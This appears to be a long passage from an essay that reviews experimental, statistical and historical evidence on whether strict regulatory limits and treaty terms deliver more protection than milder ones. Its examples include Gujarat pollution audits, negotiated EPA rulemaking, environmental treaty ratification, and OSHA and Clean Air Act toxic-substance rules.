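Countries and firms rarely have identical interests, and a single minimum may suit some badly. Kesternich, Lange and Sturm (2014), in *The impact of burden sharing rules on the voluntary provision of public goods*, gave 336 students in Magdeburg unequal stakes. The students played in groups of four, and each had 20 tokens a round. Two players in each group earned 0.7 from every token anyone contributed, and the other two earned 0.3. The group did best if everyone contributed all their tokens.

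With no rule, contributions averaged 3.9 tokens in the last five rounds. When players proposed an equal minimum and the lowest proposal bound everyone, contributions averaged 6.4 to 6.8, depending on how the experimenters worded the proposal. They also averaged 6.8 with separate minimums for players with high and low stakes. Contributions were highest, at 9.9, under a rule that equalised earnings by requiring nine times as much from players with high stakes as from the others. Both types earned more under this rule than with no rule. Under the equal minimum, players with low stakes earned slightly less than with no rule, so they had little reason to propose a high one.

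*Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) seems to find the opposite. Its 500 participants in Munich also played in groups of four, most of them with unequal stakes, but could negotiate for three minutes before investing. Some groups negotiated one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal bound all participants. In others, each player made a separate pledge, much as countries do under the 2015 Paris climate agreement. The remaining groups tried to agree unanimously on a tailored contribution for each player, as negotiators attempted for the Kyoto Protocol. For the groups with unequal stakes, the table gives promises and investments as percentages of the best possible level, including players who stayed out of the talks.

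| What the group negotiated | Promised, enforced | Invested, enforced | Promised, not enforced | Invested, not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minimum for all | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% |
| Separate pledges | 40% | 45% | 65% | 34% |
| Tailored contributions | 33% | 48% | 25% | 34% |

The single minimum did best with or without enforcement. Participation was similar in all three designs, at 82% to 88% with enforcement. The tailored design did worse because only 43% of the talks produced an agreement, although those agreements were ambitious, at 87% of the best level. When Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four players identical stakes, equal shares became the obvious deal and the tailored design did as well as the single minimum.

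That probably explains the conflict with Kesternich and colleagues, who supplied the formula for dividing the burden, so their players only had to agree on a total. Tailoring a rule to each party's circumstances can raise contributions if the parties already accept a formula, but they may fail to agree on anything if they have to bargain over every share.

Promises were a poor guide to what players did. Separate pledges averaged 40% of the best level when they were binding and 65% when they weren't, but players invested less when pledges weren't binding. Enforcement raised investment by 31 percentage points under the single minimum, compared with 11 under separate pledges and 14 under tailored contributions, so how much a negotiator gains by securing enforcement depends on the kind of agreement being enforced.

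A minimum set by the least willing party can work among four students but fail among 190 countries, because one reluctant government could bring it close to zero. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore suggest starting with a club of large economies. A later experiment by Kesternich, Lange and Sturm (2018), *On the Performance of Rule-Based Contribution Schemes Under Endowment Heterogeneity*, found that minimum rules produced smaller gains when players started with unequal, randomly assigned endowments.

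### Enforcing a demanding limit in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has strict pollution limits and a regulator that can close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. It also has the two most polluted industrial clusters in the country. Two field experiments with the state's pollution control board kept the limits but changed how the board checked on plants.

J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a project summary from a network of researchers who run field trials, describes an experiment that increased the number of inspections. The researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants for extra visits. Each of these plants was due at least one inspection a year and had a two-thirds chance of another in each of the remaining three quarters, or about three visits a year in all. The board could not choose which plants got the extra visits.

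In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that more than doubling inspections raised compliance only slightly. The board had been targeting its own visits at the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might see an inspector ten times a year, while half of all plants saw one less than once a year. Simulations based on the experiment suggest that inspections the board targets itself cut three times as much pollution as the same number of random ones. In the working-paper version, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection cost plants about half as much in the treatment group as in the comparison group, because random visits were less likely to reach the extreme polluters, who incurred most of the penalties.

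Inspections of moderate violators in Gujarat seldom led to serious punishment, so doubling the chance of an inspection did not double the expected penalty as it would in the simplest enforcement model. Plants in effect faced a laxer limit than the legal one, much like the informal standards that Kambhu described.

The other experiment improved the board's information. Since 1996 Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chooses and pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 such plants. Many audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Independent technicians repeated the readings at comparison plants and found that 29% of audits had falsely reported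 pollution below the limit. Many of the false figures were just below it, where they would attract little attention.

For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings, and in the second year an auditor's pay depended on accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, to about 6%. Some auditors worked for both groups of plants at once and reported more truthfully on the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, whose owners had the most to fear from an accurate report.

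Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so their trial can't show how much each contributed, though they found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Copying only central payment, for example in audits of AI developers, might achieve less than the full set of changes.

The two trials show that how much protection a fixed, demanding limit provides depends heavily on how compliance is checked. Neither varied the limit, so they don't show whether a laxer one would have produced more compliance. A regulator facing widespread violations can sometimes get more protection from better measurements than from relaxing the rule or sending more inspectors. Even so, if emissions fall mostly at the dirtiest plants, many others could remain above the limit.

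### When a mild measure weakens support for a strict one

People may also lose interest in a strict rule once someone offers them an easier one. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein write in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that they decided to test this after economist Richard Thaler pointed out that critics who warned of the effect had cited no evidence for it. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a different default, that leaves people free to choose otherwise. Their nudge would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

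Mother Jones' *Support for climate change policies is a mile wide and an inch deep* (2019) reports that support for a carbon tax was 70% before respondents heard about a nudge and 53% afterwards, and that a second round produced a similar drop. Hagmann and colleagues found the effect across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking. They think the nudge gives people false hope that a problem can be solved without much cost.

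According to Carnegie Mellon University, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax when the researchers told respondents how little the nudge would achieve, or how the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Respondents who learned of the nudge's small effect were still just as willing to support it. People can therefore support both measures if someone tells them how weak the nudge is, but its sponsors may have little reason to do so.

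Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, studied a similar effect when industry regulates itself. Writing for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra suggested that firms may do more than the law requires to convince citizens, activists and politicians that costly new rules are unnecessary. In the 2018 experiments, voters, environmental activists and government officials received information about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

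That condition makes the strategy harder to use, since a few firms that refuse to join can make it fail for the rest. The result for officials and activists is more worrying than the result for voters, because officials and activists draft rules and campaign for them. But both sets of experiments measure stated support shortly after people read a description. A fall from 70% to 53% still leaves a majority in favour, and neither study follows a bill through a legislature. The experiments show how a weak measure could crowd out a strict one, but not how often this has happened.

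### Can a radical demand sink a moderate one?

A nudge reduces support for a tax because it looks like a cheap substitute, but a severe proposal does not necessarily reduce support for a mild one. The severe proposal can't make the mild one look unnecessary in that way, and it might make it look more reasonable. Alternatively, people who dislike the severe proposal might turn against anything associated with it. Researchers on social movements call these the positive and negative radical-flank effects.

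Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments, with 1,116 American participants in the first and 1,656 in the second. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate group whose description never changed. The researchers independently varied whether the first group's demands were radical and whether its tactics were. In the climate experiment, the moderate demand was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the radical one was to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Radical tactics included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

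Radical tactics slightly increased support for the moderate group, from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment and from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in an experiment about animal rights. Both increases were about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants seemed to see the moderate group as less extreme by comparison and to identify with it more.

Radical demands are closer to the question of strict rules, and they had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. In the climate experiment, the moderate group's average support was about 71.0 when the other group's demand was moderate and 71.5 when it was radical. Given the number of participants, an effect of more than about three points in either direction is unlikely. The radical demand reduced support for the group that made it, by nearly two points out of seven in the animal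 rights experiment.

This is limited evidence against the idea that an extreme demand automatically discredits a moderate one. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues say may favour a contrast between them. Nobody tried to persuade participants that the groups were the same, as opponents of a bill might do. Participants also rated a campaign group that mostly did education and lobbying, rather than choosing between a strict law, a weak law and no law.

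Later results on tactics are mixed. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran experiments on a British campus protest about sustainable catering (485 participants) and an American anti-fracking movement (455 participants). A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British case, but in the American case the significant effect was a drop in support for the radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which disruptive or destructive protest reduced support for the cause. That could hurt moderates too, although Simpson and colleagues found no drop in broader support for climate policy.

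A strict proposal could crowd out a modest one by using up legislative time or uniting opponents, even if no one's opinion of the modest one fell. Opinion experiments would miss these effects. A direct test would give groups of participants limited time, have some groups consider a strict proposal first, and count how often a weaker one still passed.

The closest evidence on this comes from laboratory games in which talks can fail. Kesternich, Gallier and Sturm let groups vote on a rule for sharing the burden of a public good. Groups that agreed did better on average, but in groups that failed to agree, cooperation collapsed to below the level in groups that had never had a choice. The failed attempt itself seems to have done harm, although the groups disagreed over who should pay, not how strict the rule should be. In Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, more than half the talks on tailored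 contributions failed, yet overall investment was about the same as with separate pledges. The loss was larger relative to the single minimum, which achieved 83% with enforcement instead of 48%. But the experimenters decided which kind of deal each group could negotiate, so the result shows how much groups would lose by pursuing the harder deal if the simpler one were available, not whether they would choose to pursue it.

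## Statistical comparisons of negotiated rules and treaties

Unlike experimenters, researchers who study real negotiations can't decide who bargains or over what, so they compare existing rules and treaties with others that seem similar. One group of studies compares federal rules that American agencies negotiated with the affected parties against rules the agencies wrote in the ordinary way. Another compares the number of ratifications for environmental treaties with and without demanding terms.

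### Does negotiation save time and prevent lawsuits?

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised that if firms and environmental groups settled their differences before an agency proposed a rule, the agency would finish sooner and face fewer lawsuits. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked both promises against federal records. Agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings by the end of 1996. They had abandoned 13, were still working on 19 and had issued final rules in 35. Those 35 rules were less than a tenth of 1% of all federal rules in the period. Twelve of them came from EPA, the agency supporters had made most of their claims about.

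Coglianese counted the days from an agency's public notice that it intended to negotiate until it published the final rule. EPA's 12 negotiated rules took 1,013 days on average, about three months less than the 1,108 days Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong had earlier found for EPA's more substantial rules. Different starting points could account for the whole difference. Kerwin and Furlong started counting when a rule entered EPA's internal tracking system, which added more than four months for the four negotiated rules in their study. EPA also had three unfinished negotiated rules, and issuing them at the end of 1996 would have raised Coglianese's average to 1,129 days. Kerwin and Furlong had reported that negotiation saved eleven months, but they based this on only the four negotiated rules in their study, which turned out to be unusually quick.

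Opponents challenged 6 of the 12 EPA rules in court. Whether that is a lot depends on how often opponents usually challenge EPA rules. Coglianese found much lower rates in court records than the 80% that officials and scholars commonly cite, and found that the 80% figure came from a rough estimate by EPA staff rather than a study. William Reilly's remark that opponents contested four out of five EPA decisions is a version of the same figure.

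| EPA rules | Share challenged in court |
|---|---|
| All rules, 1987–1991 | 26% |
| Significant rules under two major statutes, 1980–1991 | 35% |
| The most costly rules under those statutes, 1983–1991 | 57% |
| All 12 negotiated rules | 50% |
| The four negotiated rules that EPA classed as major | 75% |

Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation provokes lawsuits. If negotiated rules had the same 35% chance of a challenge as other significant rules, six or more of the 12 would still be challenged in court about one time in five. The record is less consistent with a White House review's claim that negotiation had reduced EPA's litigation rate to 20%. At that rate, six or more challenges would occur only about 2% of the time.

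The individual cases suggest why agreement didn't prevent lawsuits. A committee can't bind groups that aren't on it, and three chemical trade associations with no seat in the talks on wood furniture coatings sued over a list of suspect chemicals that the participants had agreed to add. Negotiators can also miss problems, as the chemical industry did with the treatment of compressors in talks on leaking equipment. It later got that part changed through a lawsuit. An asbestos industry association signed a limited consensus statement on asbestos in schools but still challenged the rule.

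Only two of the six challenges reached a judicial decision, which is about the usual proportion for EPA rules. Many lawsuits against the agency lead to further bargaining and a revised rule, so a court filing doesn't mean a rule has failed.

### Harter's objections

Philip Harter, whose 1982 proposal turned negotiated rulemaking into a working procedure, called these findings meaningless. He objected first to how Coglianese measured time, citing agencies that had published an early notice about a rule well before they decided to negotiate it. Coglianese started counting only when an agency announced that it would negotiate, so this objection misreads his method.

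Harter had a better point about the rule on leaking equipment, which took five years. Congress amended the Clean Air Act after the talks, and EPA then folded the rule into a larger one. Coglianese replied that ordinary rules face such delays too. Even counting the leaks rule only up to the committee's announcement of its last meeting, EPA's three most important negotiated air rules averaged 763 days, compared with 648 for the four major air rules in Kerwin and Furlong's sample.

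Harter told Congress that nobody had ever challenged a negotiated rule in court when the agency issued it unchanged. The furniture case contradicts this, because the challengers objected to something the committee had agreed to. Harter also attributed the lawsuits over a cleaner-gasoline rule to problems in the statute. But unclear statutes lead to lawsuits against ordinary rules too, so a fair comparison would have to exclude such cases from both groups.

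Finally, Harter argued that time and litigation hardly matter because negotiated rules are better. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, replied that Harter had offered no credible evidence of this and that none of the criticisms changed the original findings.

A more serious problem is that agencies chose which rules to negotiate. There is little sign that EPA chose the most contentious ones, for which a 50% litigation rate might be an achievement. A third of its negotiated rules were major, compared with 29% in Kerwin and Furlong's sample of major and significant rules. EPA's guidance favoured rules that affected few parties and seemed likely to produce agreement, and the agency never negotiated its broadest rules, such as the national limits on ozone and fine particles. This selection probably made negotiation look better than it was, yet the negotiated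 rules still showed no clear gain.

Schuck and Kochevar's *Reg Neg Redux* (2014) is more favourable, concluding that the criticism about time and lawsuits is true of some negotiated rules but not others. Schuck had proposed this kind of bargaining in 1979. He and Kochevar think the procedure works best when an agency can easily identify the parties, the parties are likely to make concessions, and ordinary rulemaking has become very slow. That is plausible, but an ordinary rule would probably also attract less opposition under those conditions.

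### Better rules or happier participants?

Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, argue that time and lawsuits were the wrong things to measure. They draw on Kerwin and Langbein's interviews with about 100 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules and about 50 participants in six ordinary ones. Participants in the negotiated rules reported learning more, were more satisfied and thought the resulting rule was better. Business, environmental and government participants all rated their experience more favourably than their counterparts in ordinary rulemaking did. Participants had about as much influence on EPA under either procedure. Smaller groups found the talks disproportionately expensive, although this didn't seem to reduce their influence on the outcome.

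Freeman and Langbein call the main advantage a legitimacy benefit, meaning that people who helped develop a rule found it more acceptable. They acknowledge that the interviews can't establish whether the rules were objectively better. Participants rated the process more highly when they thought the rule benefited their own organisation, but this explained only part of the difference in satisfaction.

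The sample may also favour negotiation. As Coglianese points out, only 6 of the 101 people interviewed about negotiated rules came from talks that had failed. The researchers had also dropped a bitterly disputed rule on protecting farmworkers from pesticides because they had trouble locating the participants. In a preliminary draft of the results, 76% of people in the ordinary procedure said that the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, compared with 85% of those in negotiations, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

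Neither Coglianese nor Freeman and Langbein measured how strict the rules were or how many firms later complied with them, so nobody can work out from their studies how much protection negotiation delivered. A rule that required almost nothing could satisfy every firm on the committee and attract no industry lawsuits. Coglianese mentions better compliance as a possible benefit that would be hard to measure. Freeman and Langbein say supporters hoped for it, on the theory that firms would more readily obey a rule they had helped to write.

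Bargaining doesn't always weaken a rule, however. In 1991 EPA proposed that a coal-fired power plant near the Grand Canyon cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, measured as an average over 30 days. Environmental groups wanted 90%, averaged over three hours. After two months of talks outside the formal procedure, the two sides agreed on 90% averaged over a full year. The plant accepted the larger cut in exchange for the longer averaging period, which allowed it days or weeks of higher emissions. Irrigation districts that bought electricity from the plant had taken no part in the talks and sued over the cost, but the court upheld the rule. One case can't show how often negotiators reach this kind of trade.

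### Do deeper treaties attract fewer members?

Treaties offer more data, because there are hundreds of them and governments record every ratification. Economic models predict that deeper treaties, which require more of their members, will attract fewer of them. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested this on 211 global environmental treaties in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* By 2006, each treaty had between 1 and 180 ratifications. They argue that depth has several dimensions, so they recorded separately whether each treaty had numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement, a procedure for settling disputes, aid for members and a secretariat. The estimates below adjust for how long a treaty had been open, its subject, and whether it dealt with a shared global resource.

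| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not significant) |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Aid for any member | +79% |
| Aid for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

Bernauer and colleagues find little evidence of a trade-off and conclude that negotiators needn't always weaken a treaty to gain members. This reading is generous because numerical targets, the feature closest to stringency, are associated with fewer ratifications. Whether the lost ratifications matter depends on what the targets achieve. If all members were alike, a treaty with 30% fewer members would need each to cut 43% more pollution to achieve the same total reduction. They would have to cut even more if the countries that stayed out were the biggest polluters.

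The result for monitoring and enforcement is encouraging only if those provisions have some practical effect. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that many may be nominal, in which case governments would have no reason to avoid them.

The measure of targets is also crude. It records only whether a treaty contains a number, so a 1% cut counts the same as a 50% cut. The least ambitious treaty in the ten-party example, which required countries to do only what they would have done anyway, would count as deep if it stated that amount as a number. The 30% therefore estimates the effect of precision, which may be quite different from the effect of stringency.

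Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, are less optimistic. They followed 162 countries and 220 treaties from 1950 to 2000, recording each year whether countries that had not yet ratified a treaty did so. They call a treaty hard if it has at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. The odds that a country would ratify a hard treaty in a given year were almost 24% lower than for a soft one. The odds of ratification were also about a third lower in countries whose constitutions require a legislative supermajority than in those that require no legislative approval.

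In absolute terms, a hard treaty's chance of ratification was only about 0.1 percentage points a year lower, because ratification is rare in any one year. But small yearly differences add up. If each of 160 countries had a 1% chance of ratifying a soft treaty every year, about 29 would have joined after 20 years. With odds 24% lower, about 23 would have joined a hard one.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They share two researchers and much of their data, so they are not independent tests. Both are consistent with numerical targets deterring countries from ratifying. Spilker and Koubi combine three features into one label, so they can't show which of them deters ratification. One of the three, dispute settlement, was associated with more ratifications when Bernauer and colleagues examined it separately. Spilker and Koubi also concede that they measured how precise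 the obligations were, not how much countries would have to change.

Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022) survey this literature in *The Participation Dilemma* and conclude that stricter agreements deter countries from joining. They also conclude that some features can strengthen a treaty without deterring members, such as financial aid or a rule that the treaty takes effect only when enough countries have joined. In Leinaweaver's study of 55 agreements, which they describe, precise targets were associated with more ratifications, perhaps because they made the commitment more credible. This contradicts the result for targets in the larger sample.

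Bellelli and colleagues warn that stringency is so hard to measure that researchers often can't tell whether a treaty requires more than its members would have done alone. They consider the evidence too limited to confirm or refute the economic models. At most, the statistics support the conclusion that precise obligations probably reduce a treaty's membership and aid probably increases it. They don't show how many members a treaty would lose if negotiators doubled the cut it required.

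### Terms that negotiators drop

All these figures come from treaties that negotiators concluded. Negotiators remove terms that they expect governments to reject, so the strict terms that survive are mostly in treaties where strictness placed little burden on governments.

Suppose negotiators deal with ten environmental problems, five easy to solve and five hard. The table shows how many countries would ratify each kind of treaty.

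| | Vague wording | Firm target |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five easy problems | 120 | 100 |
| Each of the five hard problems | 100 | 20 |

Suppose that a firm target reduces a treaty's membership by 20 on an easy problem and by 80 on a hard one, an average of 50 across ten treaties split evenly between the two. Negotiators expect this, so they write firm targets for the easy problems and vague wording for the hard ones. A researcher who later compares the treaties finds that both kinds have 100 members each. Firm targets therefore seem to have no effect on membership, although using them everywhere would have cut the five treaties on hard problems from 100 members to 20.

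Statistical adjustments can reduce this bias if researchers can measure how hard each problem was. Controlling for a treaty's subject helps a little, but two pollution treaties can differ greatly in cost. The data also leave out talks that collapsed without producing a treaty.

Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries from ratifying, but they give two reasons to think the bias isn't severe. First, the number of ratifications varies widely between treaties, whereas it should vary little if negotiators tailored every treaty to what governments would accept. Second, their main results hold when they look separately at rich and poor, large and small, and democratic and autocratic countries. The variation in ratifications shows that negotiators often misjudge or ignore what governments will ratify, but they may still anticipate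 it in part, which would hide some of the trade-off. Comparing groups of countries also can't reveal the effect of terms that negotiators had already removed for all of them.

The 648% increase associated with aid, by contrast, probably overstates aid's effect. Negotiators who need developing countries to join are more likely to offer them money, so some of the treaties with aid would have attracted many members without it.

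The missing proposals matter even more for crowding out. If the failure of a strict draft also prevented a workable compromise, neither would appear among the 211 treaties or the 220. Finding such cases requires drafts and records of the talks.

### How treaties grow

Counting ratifications on one date also misses later ratifications and amendments. The Montreal Protocol gained 151 parties after it took effect in 1989, and its members amended it 19 times between 1990 and 2018, extending it to more substances. By contrast, a 1950 convention on protecting birds has never changed.

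*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines what distinguishes treaties that grow from those that don't. It scores 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015 on how far each restricts or encourages trade, using 48 types of provision. Agreements with more trade restrictions later had more amendments and more new members.

The paper proposes a separate explanation for each result. Restrictions can create businesses that profit from stricter rules. Some of the firms that had lobbied against the Montreal Protocol later developed substitutes for the banned chemicals, and by the early 1990s they were campaigning to tighten it. Restrictions can also hurt businesses in countries that stay out of a treaty. The members of an Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries, and the owners of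 those ships pressed their governments to join. Belize, Honduras and Panama were among the countries that reformed their fisheries and became members.

If these explanations are right, they help show how a treaty can become stricter without losing members, a question the participation models leave open. Trade restrictions make staying out more expensive, so a treaty with them can impose stricter requirements. A modest first agreement may then be a reasonable start, provided it contains something that will later create pressure to join and to tighten it.

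The evidence for this shows only an association. Negotiators may include trade restrictions mainly where they expect industry to find substitutes, and those treaties might have grown without the restrictions. The Montreal Protocol also gave developing countries money, and it allows two-thirds of its parties to adopt tighter limits that bind all the others, so its growth can't be credited to trade restrictions alone. Amendments and accessions also change only a treaty's text and membership, so a treaty could accumulate dozens of both while the problem it was meant to solve got worse.

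## Case histories: toxic substances at work and in the air

The records on American toxic-substance rules are fuller than treaty databases, which leave out the proposals that negotiators dropped. They include committee votes, withdrawn rules and court decisions, and are the main historical evidence on whether strict limits for a few chemicals have left many others with no limits.

### Mendeloff's argument

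In *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), Mendeloff argued that American agencies set limits on toxic substances too strictly, and that this was one reason they had set so few. The main example was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers most workplaces other than mines. In its first decade, OSHA regulated 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single rule that set no exposure limits. It had not acted on more than thirty other new or lower limits recommended by a federal research institute.

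John Morrall and Ivy Broder provided the evidence that limits were too strict by estimating what OSHA's standards cost for each cancer death they prevented. The estimates were $3.5 million for acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, $4.5 million for coke-oven emissions, $18.9 million for benzene, and $20.2 million for arsenic. By comparison, the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs implied a value of roughly $200,000 to $5 million per death. The cost estimates are averages, and the last part of a reduction usually costs the most. The acrylonitrile standard cut exposure from 20 parts per million (ppm) to 2, and Mendeloff thought that going from 3 ppm to 2 probably cost at least twice the average per death prevented.

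Mendeloff describes several ways strictness could reduce the number of rules. OSHA usually sought the strictest limit that would survive in court. A stricter limit needed more evidence to satisfy judges and White House reviewers, so each rule took longer and occupied more staff. It also gave industry more reason to sue. Political support may also weaken as total costs rise. People who would accept spending $1 billion a year to prevent 100 fatal cancers might balk at $100 billion to prevent 10,000, although the cost per cancer is the same. Anyone who expects a new rule to be far too strict may prefer no rule.

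Suppose an agency could issue either one standard a year that cuts exposure by 95% or five that each cut it by 50%. Mendeloff thought the five would very likely cost less per death prevented. If the five substances do equal harm, and harm is proportional to exposure, the five standards would also prevent more than two and a half times as much harm. But the single strict standard would prevent more if its target caused over 53% of the combined harm, and hazards can be that unequal. Asbestos accounted for almost 90% of the cancer deaths that the five OSHA standards in the cost estimates would prevent, and preventing each of those asbestos deaths would cost less than $200,000.

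The best example of a milder rule moving faster was the one for acrylonitrile. OSHA did not set the limit as low as technology allowed, and this was its only major rule that industry had not challenged in court. One rule is little evidence, and Mendeloff acknowledged that the claim about lost health benefits rested on "a much weaker empirical case" than the conceptual argument. The article's title was a question, but the subtitle of his later book, *The dilemma of toxic substance regulation* (1988), states the answer as fact, "how overregulation causes underregulation at OSHA".

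### A duty that EPA avoided

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 required EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and, within about a year of listing each one, to set emission limits that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". The section did not mention cost. EPA assumed that any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk, so a literal reading could require zero emissions and close whole industries.

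Graham, in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (1985), explains why this discouraged EPA from listing pollutants. Once EPA listed one, any citizen could sue to enforce the deadline, and EPA could take it off the list only by showing that it was clearly not hazardous. The agency therefore studied each candidate at length before listing it. A health assessment took one to two years to draft and three to six months to review. In 1977 EPA identified 37 priority pollutants. By June 1983 it had started assessments for 19 of them, and its science advisers had approved two of the assessments.

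When Graham wrote, EPA had listed eight pollutants and issued final standards for five. By 1990, seven pollutants had standards, according to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992). Graham points out that EPA administrators with different politics had all made slow progress, which suggests that the statute was at fault.

The statute explains only part of EPA's record. EPA listed and proposed nothing under section 112 while Anne Gorsuch ran it from 1981 to 1983, although earlier administrators had done more under the same text. The strict duty also gave environmental groups leverage. EPA issued its final standards for asbestos, beryllium and mercury only after one such group obtained a court order.

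Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, allows a rough comparison of two strict laws. In 1974 the deaths of three workers from a rare liver cancer became national news. OSHA responded within the year with a limit of 1 ppm, close to the lowest level that instruments could detect, according to *Liberalism at Work*, a history of the agency. EPA took until 1976 to limit emissions of the gas, because it wanted to avoid both defying the wording of section 112 and shutting down the industry. OSHA did not face that choice, because its law requires strict protection only "to the extent feasible". Workers' much higher exposures probably also made OSHA's case more urgent.

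EPA eventually required the best available technology for vinyl chloride instead of zero emissions. An environmental group sued, and EPA apparently agreed in a settlement to tighten the standard, but it never did. The few limits EPA set were much milder than the law seemed to require.

### Symbolic legislation

The legal scholar John Dwyer named laws of this kind in his 1990 article "The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation". Giovinazzo (2019) summarises the criticism that such mandates are "more symbolic than functional" because they set the lofty goal of a risk-free environment without explaining how to reach it. Legislators can take credit for the promise and leave the agency to decide how much risk is acceptable.

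The politics of 1970 fit this account fairly well. Graham notes that Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely presidential candidate, wanted to rebut the campaigner Ralph Nader's charge that he was soft on polluters. The Senate passed Muskie's clean air bill unanimously. But the Senate committee expected section 112 to cover only a limited number of pollutants, and mentioned asbestos, cadmium, mercury and beryllium. Near-bans may have seemed practical for four substances, but they became much less so once scientists had identified dozens of airborne carcinogens. Some of the trouble therefore came from applying the law to a problem its sponsors hadn't foreseen.

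### What changed in 1990

By the early 1980s both environmentalists and industry wanted Congress to amend section 112. In 1982 John Dingell, the chairman of a House committee, backed a bill that would have based emission limits on technological and economic feasibility. The committee rejected it by 21 votes to 20. It then voted 22 to 20 for a rival bill that kept health as the basis for limits and would have listed all 37 priority pollutants automatically if EPA failed to decide on them within four years. Congress passed neither bill.

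This case comes close to meeting the test for crowding out, which requires that a weaker rule was available, had enough support and lost because of the strict one. Dingell's bill was a worked-out alternative, and supporters of health-based limits defeated it by a single vote. But the committee's own bill then failed with the rest of that year's Clean Air Act revision, and Dingell's version might have failed too.

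Some people who wanted strict protection didn't insist on a health-only test. In 1982, a Senate committee approved a bill that would have started with the best available controls and tightened them where they didn't protect health. *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, a 1986 article, reports that environmentalists were offering to accept limits based on the best available technology in exchange for a longer list of pollutants. Mendeloff had worried that such groups would be too attached to the symbolism of strict rules to make this trade.

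In 1990 Congress amended section 112 of the Clean Air Act to name more than 100 pollutants and require EPA to set technology-based limits for them. EPA had regulated only seven in the previous two decades. Because EPA had already been using technology as its guide for vinyl chloride, the change may have sacrificed little emission reduction per plant while greatly increasing the share of the hazard covered.

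This supports Mendeloff's argument, but Congress replaced the health-only test and took the decision about what to list away from EPA at the same time. The House committee's 1982 bill would have sped up listing and kept the health test, which might also have produced more limits, although EPA would still have had to decide whether the law allowed anything above zero. The jump from seven to more than 100 also measures what Congress required of EPA, not how far emissions fell.

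### OSHA issued more rules when it was stricter

OSHA's record in its first two decades fits the argument less well. Under Presidents Nixon and Ford, according to *Liberalism at Work*, the agency mostly deferred to employers and gave cost a large role in setting limits. Under President Carter, the agency, led by the public health professor Eula Bingham, aimed for the lowest feasible exposure. It returned to a more business-friendly approach under President Reagan. In *Workplace Regulation Gone Wrong*, Bingham lists OSHA's health standards by year, so the three periods can be compared.

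| Period | Health standards issued | Of which limits on particular substances | Such limits per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1976 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1977–January 1981 | 10 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 1981–1987 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |

Limits came about three times as fast in the strictest period as in the first, so evidently strictness was not the main obstacle and political will mattered more.

Bingham's OSHA might still have issued more than six rules if it had been just as determined but set milder limits. All six date from 1978, and OSHA found it harder to set new health rules afterwards, as Mendeloff's idea of limited political tolerance would predict. The six include the acrylonitrile rule, which nobody challenged in court.

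Shapiro and McGarity, in *Reorienting OSHA* (1989), put most of the blame on constraints imposed on OSHA by outsiders. The agency had too few scientists, and many of the government's specialists on workplace disease worked in another department. Its top job was vacant for a total of 29 months between 1971 and 1986. Firms also gained from delay. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the regulator approves it, so it has a reason to supply data quickly, whereas a factory owner saves money for as long as a new exposure limit is under discussion. The incentive to delay exists for any limit that costs money, but is weaker when the limit costs little.

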